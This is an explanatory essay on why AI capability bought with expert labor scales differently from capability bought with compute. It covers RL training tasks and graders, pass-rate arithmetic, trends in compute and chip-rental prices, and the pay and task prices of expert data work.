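# Why AI capability bought with expert labor scales differently from capability bought with compute

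## Two ways to buy capability: compute and expert labor

Developers of large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, pay for improvement in two main ways. They buy compute, the arithmetic that chips perform to train or run a model, which they count in operations or chip-hours. They also buy expert labor, the paid time of lawyers, doctors, programmers and other skilled people who write examples, exercises and grading rules for models to learn from. The developer's own researchers are another large cost, but they fall outside this comparison. Unlike an hour of a lawyer's time, compute has been getting cheaper for decades. Some writers conclude that AI progress will become slower and more expensive than one would expect from the history of compute.

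Whether that follows depends on what compute and expert labor each contribute during training. Training a model to write a due-diligence report for a merger illustrates both contributions.

### One skill, from general text to practice

When one company wants to buy another, its lawyers read the target's contracts, employment agreements, tax records and lawsuits in an online archive called a data room, then write a memo on the risks. Pereyra (2026), in *Extending Legal Agent Bench to M&A Due Diligence*, describes an imitation data room that the legal software company Harvey built for AI systems. It holds more than 3,500 documents, or about 45 million tokens, the word fragments that models read. Some of the planted problems are easy to state, such as an important customer that could cancel its contract if the company changes hands. Others are missing documents, such as the lease for a key office.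 The hardest require a lawyer to connect technical specifications with internal legal memos and then make a judgment about copyright law.

A model first learns from general text by predicting the next token. Developers spend nearly all the money at this stage on compute and the engineers who run it. They seldom pay the people who wrote the text, as Kandpal and Raffel (2025) point out in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*. The model learns a good deal of law this way, but not the habit of reading 3,500 documents. In Harvey's *Post-Training RLM Agents for End-to-End M&A Diligence*, seven general-purpose models with standard tools met an average of 23.3% of the grading criteria across 50 data rooms, and no run read more than 1% of a room. The average rose to 62.4% when Harvey's engineers let a lead model divide the room among helper models, so much of the shortfall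 had nothing to do with training.

Post-training comes next and gives a model particular skills and behavior. In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers, offers lawyers an hourly fee in its job listing *Corporate Lawyer* to invent realistic due-diligence scenarios and write "golden" reference answers. People are the main expense here, because running a model over one finished memo costs very little compared with writing it.

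Once a model can sometimes do the job, though, the examples don't have to come from people. Harvey took GLM-5.2, an open model that often stopped early or delegated too little, and trained it on its own successful runs. Its score on 20 unseen data rooms rose from 46.1% to 60.1%. According to Harvey, the model was already capable of the good behavior, and training made it reliable.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, its attempts are scored, and training reinforces the successful ones. Harvey trained a smaller Qwen model this way. After 40 rounds of training, its score on 50 unseen data rooms had risen from 29.9% to 63.0%. The share of each room that it read rose from 62% to 96%, although it was not rewarded directly for reading. The compute went into running the attempts, each of which could take an hour or more. Experts contributed through the scoring, which for one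 fictional bank checked the memo against 571 separate criteria.

In a larger run, Harvey trained Tenet, a model for general legal work, on about 1,750 tasks. It sampled eight attempts at a time for each task and used roughly 150 Nvidia B300 chips for two months. If the chips ran throughout, that is about 216,000 chip-hours, or about 120 per task. After training, the model completed almost twice as many unseen tasks as before. Harvey credits Mercor and others with providing the expert data that made training at this scale possible, and with checking and repairing model-written data.

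### Who makes the parts of a task

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research organization Epoch AI. They distinguish the environment, where the model acts, from the task, which consists of an instruction and a grader. Their interviewees do not all use the words this way, but the distinction is useful because different people make the two parts.

| Part | In the legal example | Who or what produces it |
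|---|---|---|
| Environment: the simulated setting | A data room, with tools to search, read and write files | Software engineers; models can draft the documents and experts correct them |
| Instruction | About 50 words, phrased as a partner's request | Lawyers |
| Grader: whatever scores the attempt | A rubric (a list of pass-or-fail criteria) and a judge that applies it | Lawyers write the rubric; a language model does the judging |
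| Rollout: one attempt at the task | Sometimes over 1,000 steps and hundreds of thousands of tokens | The model in training, using compute |

The same arrangement is used across the professions. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how engineers build the setting, while doctors, lawyers and finance professionals design the tasks, write expected solutions and specify what earns a reward. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* describes how practicing lawyers broke real client matters into the jobs a partner would give an associate, then wrote down what the partner would check. The resulting benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, has 1,749 tasks and more than 100,000 criteria. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a similar benchmark, investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers wrote 480 tasks set in 33 simulated projects.

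Programming is an exception. Kourabi and Patel describe a pipeline that automatically filtered 450,000 proposed code changes from the public site GitHub into 21,336 tasks, with the projects' own tests as graders. Experts wrote that code and those tests too, but years earlier and for their own purposes. There is no comparable collection of graded due-diligence memos to draw on.

Most of the compute goes to rollouts, the model's attempts at a task. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) expected a task to soon need 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each. At $15 per million tokens, the price customers then paid for output from the model Grok 4, those attempts would cost $480 per training run, or $2,400 over five runs.

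### Why a task must sometimes fail

None of that compute teaches the model anything if every attempt gets the same score. The reason is in the arithmetic of the update. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, compares attempts at the same task with one another. In a simple version, attempt i with score rᵢ, out of G attempts, receives an "advantage" of

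Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G) / G

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and score 1, while the other six fail and score 0. The average is 0.25, so each success gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average, so every advantage is 0. The model then doesn't change, but the developer has still paid for eight rollouts.

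Between these extremes, the signal is strongest when about half the attempts succeed. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, reach this result from four different measures. One is the number of success-failure pairs the method can compare, which is 16 if four of eight attempts succeed and seven if only one does. Another is the chance that a group of N attempts contains both successes and failures, which is 1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ for a pass rate p. With eight attempts, that chance is over 99% at a pass rate of 50% and about 15% at 2%.

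A developer can respond by sampling more. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) discards tasks whose attempts all succeed or all fail, and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of useful ones. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that getting at least one success and one failure on a single task takes an average of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts, where p is the pass rate. That is three attempts at a pass rate of one half, 50 at 2% and 1,000 at 0.1%, while at zero no number of attempts is enough.

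Tasks with a pass rate of zero need something other than more attempts. In *Max Out GRPO Signal*, Beliaev (2026) gave models the opening of a correct solution to each hard mathematics problem, adjusted its length to keep the success rate near one half, and removed it before training ended. With equal training compute, the smallest model reached 2.1 times the accuracy of plain GRPO on unseen problems, and a model about three times as large reached 1.6 times. Because the gain shrank with size and the comparison leaves out a one-time calibration, it is hard to say how much a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given date) would benefit. Still, the experiment shows that missing information can be the obstacle, and that the information need not come from a person, since another model, DeepSeek's R1, wrote the solutions.

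Detailed rubrics loosen the condition. If two bad memos meet 20 and 23 of 50 criteria, a model can learn from the difference. Harvey's reward for Tenet includes the fraction of criteria that a memo meets. A lawyer who splits one judgment into 50 smaller ones therefore provides a training signal as well as a standard for judging memos.

In practice, developers look for tasks within a fairly narrow range of difficulty. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Finding such tasks can take substantial compute. According to Patel and Kourabi's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it did for Alibaba's Qwen team, even though the team used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs for that stage of training.

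At the other end, one interviewee suggested dropping a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%, so tasks stop being useful as the model improves. Zhu and colleagues can keep tasks useful somewhat longer by making the model continue from the opening of one of its own failed attempts, which makes an easy task harder. Their method still discards a task when all eight attempts succeed.

### Price, spending and capability per dollar

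People discussing compute and expert labor often confuse price, quantity and spending. Price is what one unit costs, such as a chip-hour or an hour of a lawyer's time. Spending is price multiplied by the number of units bought, so it can rise while the price falls. If compute becomes half as expensive and developers buy four times as much, they spend twice as much. Epoch AI estimates that the hardware and energy cost of the final training run for frontier models has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, while each operation was getting cheaper. Similarly, a data vendor's fast-growing revenue is not evidence that experts now charge more, since developers may be hiring more of them.

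Capability per dollar is how much a model improves for each additional dollar spent on an input. It depends on the input's price and on what the developer already has. A hundred new legal tasks are worth a lot to a developer with idle chips and nothing left to train on, but very little to one that cannot afford the compute for rollouts. Barber and Denain can therefore call task creation a key bottleneck while reporting that developers spend far more on compute.

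Money spent on compute can also buy more capability when chip prices don't change. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI finds that the training compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, with very wide uncertainty, and that better data may account for most of the fall. If so, some of the apparent improvement in compute is due to better data, which comes partly from experts and partly from automatic filtering.

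Comparisons of spending on expert labor and compute also depend on which compute is counted. Denain and Wu explain that the final training run is only the last step in developing a model. Before that run, developers also use compute for experiments, for generating synthetic data (training data that a model writes), and for models they never release. Expert labor can seem to be most of the cost if only the final run is counted, but a small part of it if all of this compute is included.

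### The argument in five premises

With those distinctions in place, the case for a slowdown goes as follows.

1. A growing part of the gains in capability depends on expert labor.
2. Compute gets exponentially cheaper.
3. Expert work does not.
4. Compute cannot fully replace expert work.
5. Developers must buy expert work again for each advance.

The conclusion is that progress per dollar slows and that forecasts based on compute trends overestimate its pace. As an illustration, suppose each advance requires $1 million of compute and $1 million of expert work, and the price of compute halves three times. The cost of an advance falls from $2 million to $1.5 million, then $1.25 million, then $1.125 million. A forecaster who applied the compute trend to the total cost would have expected $250,000. Expert work becomes more expensive relative to compute, which economists call the Baumol effect.

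The argument depends on premises 4 and 5 more than it seems to. If compute could replace the experts, developers would shift their money to the cheaper input, and the million spent on experts would shrink. If one purchase of expert data served every later advance, developers would spend that million only once.

The main positions in the debate accept different parts of this argument. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster and writer Dwarkesh Patel (2026) makes a strong case for the first premise. He thinks data is the real driver of progress and that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. He also thinks the economics still work, because a developer can spread the cost of training over billions of uses. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang go further on cost. They put the 2024 revenue of data-labeling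 companies at about 3.1 times the compute cost of that year's leading final training runs, and expect human data to become the bottleneck if the trends continue.

Erdil and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, treat data and compute as complements, so that spending heavily on one without the other is wasteful. They predict that spending on the two will rise in proportion. Their company sells RL environments, which gives them an interest in that prediction. Barber and Denain expect compute to remain the dominant cost. They compare the $1 billion or more that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on environments in a year with a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026.

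The most direct challenge to premise 4 is that models will take over the experts' work. Kourabi and Patel reported in January 2026 that people still wrote most rubrics, though some companies were trying to have models do it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers a later stage, when models outperform the people who would be teaching them. Models then have to produce better examples themselves, because there is no better expert to hire, and this takes considerable compute. Forethought expects each step of progress to take longer as a result, perhaps half again as long, but still expects the steps to get shorter over time.

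## How the price of compute changes

The second premise of the argument is that compute gets exponentially cheaper. How fast depends on what "the price of compute" means, and people use the phrase for at least four different things.

| What is being priced | Recent change | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| One operation on purchased hardware | About 1.5 times cheaper a year | Computing power divided by spending |
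| One hour on a rented chip | Up 38% from October 2025 to March 2026, with cuts by November | Surveys of buyers and sellers |
| A fixed score on a test | About 13 times cheaper a year | The cheapest model and setting that reach the score |
| Training a model to a fixed level | About 3 times less compute a year, or 16 times and more on some estimates | Compute used by successive models of similar ability |

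The three halvings in the earlier example take about five years at a rate of 1.5 times a year, but ten months at 13 times a year.

### The price of an operation

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling 13-fold a year, six times as fast as the price of compute. If "six times as fast" compares compound rates, the price of compute would be falling by a factor of about 1.5 a year (the sixth root of 13), so an operation would cost about a third less each year.

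The compute series behind that comparison covers 1940 to 2001 (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), so it can't show what is happening now. Newer figures allow a rough check. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, or grown about 1.6 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives about 1.6 times as much computing power per dollar each year. The true figure is probably a little lower, because AI chips take a growing share of that spending and other companies buy them too. Nothing in these figures suggests that hardware alone gets cheaper at anything like 13 times a year.

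### Why fixed performance gets cheaper so much faster

Epoch AI used to estimate that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) replaced that range with an average over five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. It tracks the lowest cost of reaching each score over time. Since 2023, the cost has fallen about 47% per quarter, or by a factor of 13 per year.

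Roodman and Bye report that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 16 to 19 a year for mathematics and 7 to 10 a year for game-based puzzles. Prices fell fastest for newly reached scores, by a factor of 75 a year, and slowed to a factor of 4.7 a year two years later. In one of their examples, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in doctoral-level physics, chemistry and biology, for about 30 cents per question in early 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold drop.

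Hardware can explain very little of that. At 1.5 times a year it would have made the question less than twice as cheap over the same period, which leaves a factor of about 400 to come from somewhere else. It helps to write the price out:

cost per question = price per operation × operations per token × tokens per question × seller's markup

Chips affect only the first term. Developers can reduce the next two by training a smaller model to match an older, larger one, or by training a model to reach the answer in fewer steps. Competition reduces the markup, which Roodman and Bye suggest is one reason prices fall quickly at first. A company can charge a premium for a new capability until rivals catch up.

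Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes. They found that prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year in total. They then looked only at open models, which any company may host, so no single seller can keep the price high, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left a factor of about 3 a year, which they attribute to more efficient algorithms. Combined with the other figures, the 13-fold yearly fall is roughly a factor of 1.5 from hardware, multiplied by 3 from algorithms and 2.9 from everything else, including lower markups. This breakdown is only a rough estimate because the numbers come from different samples.

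The timing of price declines also suggests that cheaper hardware was not their main cause. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) assembled 21,024 posted prices for AI models and adjusted them for capability. Most of the decline came in jumps, in months when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The prices of existing models, which cheaper hardware would be expected to lower steadily, fell only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026.

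Zhu finds a much slower overall decline than Roodman, though. At constant quality, the price of a token fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, and did not fall at all from January to July 2026. Some of the disagreement arises because Zhu's main index covers the whole market, while Roodman follows the cheapest option. But even the lowest price among fairly capable models fell only 37% a year in Zhu's data. The unit also matters, because a price per question includes any saving from using fewer tokens, but a price per token does not. Zhu could not establish a fall in the price per completed task, but had usable data on only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in the data behind Roodman's report.

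Both studies' estimates may be too high because newer models may have seen the benchmark questions in training. Zhu tested nine of the benchmarks used to compare older and newer models, and six showed signs of this. Leaving those six out barely changed the ranking of the models, but it lowered the main estimate of the annual fall from 40% to 29%, with a margin of error that includes no fall. If small new models do well on old benchmarks partly because they trained on them, the figure of 13 times a year overstates how fast useful work is getting cheaper.

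### Training to a fixed level

Much of the saving in running models starts in training, where developers have learned to reach the same ability with less compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how fast the required compute falls. Epoch AI estimates that it halves about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed a factor of about 4 a year. Gundlach and colleagues derived a factor of 3 a year from the price of running models, which is less direct evidence.

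Some estimates are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* groups models by capability level and tracks the least training compute needed to reach each level. That amount fell by a median factor of 16 a year and a mean of about 60, because a few levels with very steep declines pull the average up. The method must exclude proprietary models whose training compute outsiders can't estimate well. It also measures how quickly developers catch up with a level someone has already reached, which may be much easier than reaching it first.

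Better data accounts for part of the 13-fold rate, so not all of it counts as cheaper compute. A developer at the frontier also doesn't get the full benefit, because in reinforcement learning the new model itself makes the attempts, at the price of running the newest model. The 13-fold rate applies more naturally to supporting jobs, such as judging a memo against a rubric, where a model that meets last year's standard may be good enough.

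### The rising bill for the frontier

Each level of performance gets cheaper over time, but developers keep moving to higher levels. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the progress on benchmarks has required more expensive models. In Zhu's data, the average posted price rose about 7% a year while the models on sale became much more capable.

Training shows the same pattern on a larger scale. Epoch AI's 2024 study of 45 frontier models found that the cost of final training runs grew 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's newer figures, in *The finances of AI*, cover companies' entire compute bills, including the cost of serving customers. As of November 2026, those bills are growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

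Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. This growth is the product of growth in spending and growth in operations per dollar, so dividing it by an estimate of one gives the other.

| Starting assumption | Growth in spending | Growth in operations per dollar | Share of compute growth from spending |
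|---|---|---|---|
| Training costs grow as in the 2024 study | 2.4× a year | 2.1× a year | 54% |
| Spending grows like OpenAI's whole compute bill | 3× a year | 1.7× a year | 68% |
| Hardware improves 1.5× a year | 3.3× a year | 1.5× a year | 75% |
| Spending grows like Anthropic's whole compute bill | 4× a year | 1.25× a year | 86% |

The shares use logarithms because the two factors multiply. Every row is approximate. The 2024 study starts four years before the compute series, and a company's total bill need not grow at the same rate as its training runs. The 2.1 in the top row is also higher than the hardware trend, perhaps because developers have moved to less precise arithmetic, which lets a chip do more operations per second. But spending accounts for more than half of the growth in every row, and closer to three-quarters in the newer figures.

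Compute has grown mostly because developers spent more on it, and this weakens the contrast the argument relies on. If cheaper operations had produced most of the growth, expert labor would have no comparable way to scale. The comparison therefore depends partly on whether developers can increase their spending on experts in the same way, and whether there are enough experts to hire.

### When rents went up

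The price of renting AI chips rose for part of 2025 and 2026. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is a common yardstick for the rental market. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 per chip-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Until late 2025, most observers had expected H100 rents to keep falling as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived, since those do the same computation for much less money. Some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years before, so the price they paid per operation had not fallen.

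SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month and checks their answers against actual deals. The survey is better evidence than posted prices, which providers seldom update and customers may not pay. The firm also arranges some rentals itself, so it knows the market well but isn't disinterested.

Demand was part of the cause. In mid-2026 two Epoch AI researchers estimated that the number of tokens the world's chips could serve was growing 3 to 4 times a year, and demand for them about 10 times. Supply ran into shortages as well:

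- **Memory.** Contract prices for two common types were heading for about four and five times their level of a year earlier, by SemiAnalysis' account. In Epoch AI's figures, high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind used alongside AI processors, rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63%.
- **Chips and servers.** SemiAnalysis reported tight capacity for advanced chips at the manufacturer TSMC. Server makers raised prices by more than their own costs had gone up, and some cloud companies delayed or dropped orders, which made the shortage worse.
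- **Power and buildings.** Prices for data center space and gas turbines rose too. These probably do more to delay compute than to make it expensive. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data center at $38 billion and its running costs at $0.9 billion a year, so even a doubling of the running costs would add little to the total.

The increases continued into the summer. Pan's *AI算力成本节节攀升*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology outlet The Information, describes how component costs could move 40% in a week. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices by about 30% in June, and Amazon announced that it would raise prices for reserved blocks of chips by about 20% from July.

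Late in 2026, the market shifted to a sudden surplus, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. The same outlet's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reported that brokers saw some startups quietly looking for ways out of their commitments. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, SpaceX, which rents out chips from its own data centers, cut its rate for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. Rents also don't move reliably with the price of tokens. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that the two went in opposite directions over the year.

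### A pause or a break

The trend seems to have paused rather than ended. A shortage can raise the price of an operation for a year or two without changing how many operations the next chip will do per dollar, and the turn in November is what one would expect if scarcity had been holding rents up. The amount of computing power sold also kept growing, at about 2.5 times a year.

The pause was substantial, however, and left the H100's rental price about 15 months behind the trend by March 2026. If the price had fallen by a factor of 1.5 a year from October 2025, it would have been about $1.44 by then. The actual price of $2.35 was 64% higher. A developer who had budgeted on the trend would have been badly short of compute that spring.

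The case for a more lasting change rests on the suppliers. Pan reports that Nvidia's gross margin has risen by 15 to 20 percentage points over several years, and that memory makers have been putting similar pressure on their own customers. Developers may therefore benefit less from each improvement in chips than they used to. But margins cannot rise forever, while hardware improvements compound. Parekh thinks new limits on Chinese companies' access to chips may have freed some of the surplus capacity of late 2026, so that surplus is imperfect evidence too.

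A better test is whether an operation gets cheaper when one generation of hardware replaces another. A full rack of Nvidia's GB300 systems costs about $5 million, according to Pan, and a buyer expected to pay about $7 million for its successor, Vera Rubin. The rack's price rises 40%, but an operation still gets cheaper if the new rack performs more than 1.4 times as many operations. Blackwell easily passed this test against the H100's generation. If a new generation failed it, the trend would have broken.

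## How the price of expert work changes

The third premise of the argument is that expert work does not get cheaper the way compute does. That could refer to the price of an hour, of a finished task, or of a measurable improvement in a model. The three are connected:

expert cost of a gain = hourly pay × hours per task × tasks needed × vendor's markup

Hourly pay has risen slowly, at about the same pace as other professional wages. Hours per task seem likely to rise much faster, because models need longer tasks as they improve. The number of tasks needed for a given gain is the hardest to estimate, and it could fall enough to offset both increases.

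### What an hour costs

In October 2026, recruiters offered civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour to help train AI systems, condensed matter physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Most AI training work pays far less. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* puts the average for all AI trainers at about $31 an hour in early 2026. The hiring company Deel found that 30% of trainers earned $15 to $20 an hour and only 6% earned more than $100, according to ITPro's *Global demand for this one AI role has skyrocketed 283%*.

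Rates within a single profession also vary widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks the public job boards of companies that recruit for AI training, and on December 4, 2026 it counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. The table compares its figures with the staffing company HireArt's 2025 pay ranges, which Briefly's *AI model training needs are changing* summarizes.

| Field | Pay range in 2025 | Lowest platform median, December 2026 | Highest platform median, December 2026 |
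|---|---|---|---|
| Law | $80 to over $150 | $20 | $141 |
| Medicine | $60 to over $180 | $37 | $180 |
| Engineering (2025) or software (2026) | $80 to over $150 | $30 | $110 |
| Finance and accounting | not given | $18 | $180 |

Some of the spread is geographic, since platforms hire in different countries. But even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. In the category that combines law, medicine and finance, Surge AI's median was $300 and Volga Partners' was $24. These platforms are probably buying different work under the same label, perhaps a specialist's judgment in one case and routine checking in the other. Switching vendors alone could therefore change a developer's average cost a lot.

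Official statistics are better for measuring change over time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Cost Index* (2026) holds the mix of jobs fixed, so hiring more people into higher-paid jobs doesn't by itself raise it. Pay and benefits for professional and related workers in US private industry rose about 3.75% in the year to September 2026 (quarterly rises of 0.9%, 1.0%, 0.9% and 0.9%, compounded), compared with an average of about 2.7% a year since the end of 2005. Wages across private industry rose 3.1% in the latest year but fell 0.6% after inflation, so prices must have risen about 3.7%, almost as much as professional pay and benefits.

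The premise holds even if wages don't rise. If an operation gets 1.5 times cheaper every year and expert pay stays the same, the price of an expert's hour will buy 7.6 times as many operations in five years as it does today. If pay rises 3.75% a year, it will buy about nine times as many.

### The same work, or costlier people?

General professional pay may be a poor guide to a market this new. The closest thing to a price series for AI training work comes from the recruiting company Mercor. Its contractors earned an average of $85 an hour in autumn 2025, according to Data Phoenix's *mercor raises 350m at 10b valuation*. In November 2026, Mercor reported an average contracted rate of $90. If the two figures measure the same thing, the rate rose about 6%, roughly two percentage points more than general professional pay did.

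The average hourly rate a developer pays can rise even if no one's rate does. Suppose a developer buys 80 hours from generalists at $20 an hour and 20 hours from doctors at $100, for an average of $36. If it buys 50 hours from each the next year at the same rates, the average rises to $60.

Buyers seem to have made this kind of switch. In October 2025 the data-labeling company Scale AI closed its team of generalist contractors in Dallas to focus on technical and expert work, according to Breaking Even This Week, a newsletter for people who do this work. In 2026 the newsletter described Handshake AI as shedding generalists while advertising up to $500 an hour for people with doctorates in science and engineering. On Prolific, a British platform for data work, experts now make up 30% of participants, according to PYMNTS.

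Generalists, meanwhile, have reported pay cuts. *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Mercor ended a project called Musen in November 2025 and allegedly offered its workers similar work at $16 an hour, 24% less than the $21 they had earned. Futurism's *Short Changed* reports that Musen, a project for Meta, employed about 5,000 data labelers at its peak. The offer email attributed the lower rate to steadier work and a higher cap on weekly hours, so weekly earnings may have fallen less than the hourly rate.

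*Breaking Even This Week* says that effective pay on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for gig workers, fell from about $50 an hour to about $20. The $20 figure probably reflects unpaid time as well as lower rates. One project allowed three minutes of work every two days, and workers reported 40 hours of unpaid training.

Pay for experts within one field shows no clear sign of a large increase. The highest platform medians of December 2026 all fall within the 2025 ranges or at their upper end, although a median and a range are hard to compare. The strongest evidence for a real increase is at the top of the pay scale, where HireArt's figure for lawyers was "more than $150" and some advertisements now offer $400, but these are ceilings for narrow specialties. The shift toward costlier specialists looks more important than higher pay for the same work.

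Developers' labor costs rise when they move from generalists to specialists, even if neither group raises its rates. Once a model has learned what a generalist can teach it for $20 an hour, the developer has to pay a lawyer $150 an hour to teach it more.

### What a task costs

Developers mostly buy finished tasks rather than hours. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. A few especially complex programming tasks cost $20,000.

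Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, gives a similar range of $50 to $10,000 in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, the transcript of a 2026 talk. He says customers might pay $2,000 per task for legal work. He explains that if a task takes ten hours and the expert earns $150 an hour, the labor costs $1,500, and Mercor adds a margin that depends on how unusual the task is. Contractor pay is 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue, according to the research firm Sacra. At that ratio, $1,500 of labor would sell for about $2,140 to $2,500.

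Mercor bases its prices partly on labor cost, but Foody says the company also works backward from what topping a particular leaderboard would be worth to a customer. Task prices could therefore rise because AI developers have more to gain, even if experts receive none of the increase.

Task prices also depend on whether the sale is exclusive. Two founders told Barber and Denain that a developer pays four to five times as much to be the only buyer. The experts do the same work either way, but a vendor that sells to several developers can spread the cost among them. One developer might pay $400 and another $2,000 for tasks that took equally long to write, so it is hard to estimate labor costs from task prices without knowing the terms of sale.

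Environments are priced separately. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and Kourabi and Patel describe vendors hiring overseas developers to build such copies. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack. Each such environment can support hundreds of tasks. With 200 tasks per environment, the website copy adds about $100 to the cost of each task, and the Slack copy adds about $1,500.

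Building these copies is ordinary software development, so they should get cheaper as models write more of the code. But their quality may also fall. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain about the many buggy, useless websites that people had generated this way.

Large buyers have other ways to push prices down. OpenAI is building its own human data team, which lets it avoid vendors' margins. Anthropic buys from more than a dozen environment companies, and Kourabi and Patel think it wants a broad set of suppliers so that environments become a commodity. But if 60–70% of the price goes to contractors, removing the vendor saves at most 30–40%, which is about how much cheaper compute gets every year. The developer can make that saving only once, and it must then manage the experts itself.

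### Why longer tasks cost more

Even if wages and margins stay constant, a task costs more when it takes longer to solve. At $100 an hour, paying an expert to solve a one-hour task a single time costs $100. A task that takes a month of full-time work, or 160 hours, costs $16,000.

Someone usually has to complete the task to produce a reference solution, which shows what a good answer looks like, helps the expert write the grader, and is evidence that the task is possible. If a model fails every attempt, the task may be very hard or it may be broken. One founder told Barber and Denain that a task with a zero pass rate is acceptable only if a second person has solved it without seeing the answer. If the month-long task has a zero pass rate, it therefore requires two experts and costs $32,000 before anyone has checked the grader.

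Developers need longer tasks as models learn to do the short ones. Foody says that agents, models that carry out work in many steps, mostly train on tasks that take ten hours or less. He expects the next tasks to take a person 100 hours or even 1,000. At $100 an hour, solving a 1,000-hour task once costs $100,000, which is 50 times the top of the usual price range. An expert's hourly rate would take more than a century to rise 50-fold at 3.75% a year.

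Actual prices have not risen quite that steeply. Foody says that some of Mercor's tasks already take people up to a month, yet his price range stops at $10,000, well below $16,000. A calendar month may involve fewer than 160 hours of work. Prices may also be lower because experts don't start from nothing. The lawyers who wrote one of Mercor's legal environments began with a real project from their time at a large firm, so a client had already paid for much of the thinking. Programmers' old code changes are useful for the same reason. Much of the work that takes 1,000 hours must also have left records, though many of them will be confidential.

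How much the total bill rises depends on whether developers need as many long tasks as short ones. At $100 an hour, solving 1,800 one-hour tasks costs $180,000, while solving 1,800 month-long tasks (160 hours each) costs $28.8 million. If developers need only the same total number of expert hours, 11 month-long tasks are enough, and the bill hardly changes.

The truth is probably in between. A long task can have many more criteria, and the model can learn from each one. But 11 tasks could not cover much of a profession, and interviewees told Barber and Denain that a good collection needs varied tasks that progress smoothly from easy to hard.

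### The price of a gain

Foody gives one example of what it takes to improve a model. Mercor trained GLM 4.7, an open model, on 1,800 tasks like those in its APEX-Agents benchmark, using about $500,000 of compute. The model's score in corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%.

At $200 to $2,000 each, the tasks would have cost between $360,000 and $3.6 million. The total cost of the gain would then be between $860,000 and $4.1 million, with expert data making up 42% to 88% of it. Each percentage point gained in corporate law would have cost roughly $39,000 to $187,000. The real price was lower, because the model also improved on other benchmarks. Mercor sells tasks like these, so it had an incentive to choose a favorable example.

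We can't tell from one training run whether gains are getting cheaper, but there are good reasons to expect different trends for different kinds of gain. Better general models make existing tasks more useful. A dataset too hard for last year's model may be the right difficulty for this year's, without any more expert work. In the Sequoia Capital talk, Foody says Mercor was already repeating many of its training runs with Kimi K3, a newer open model.

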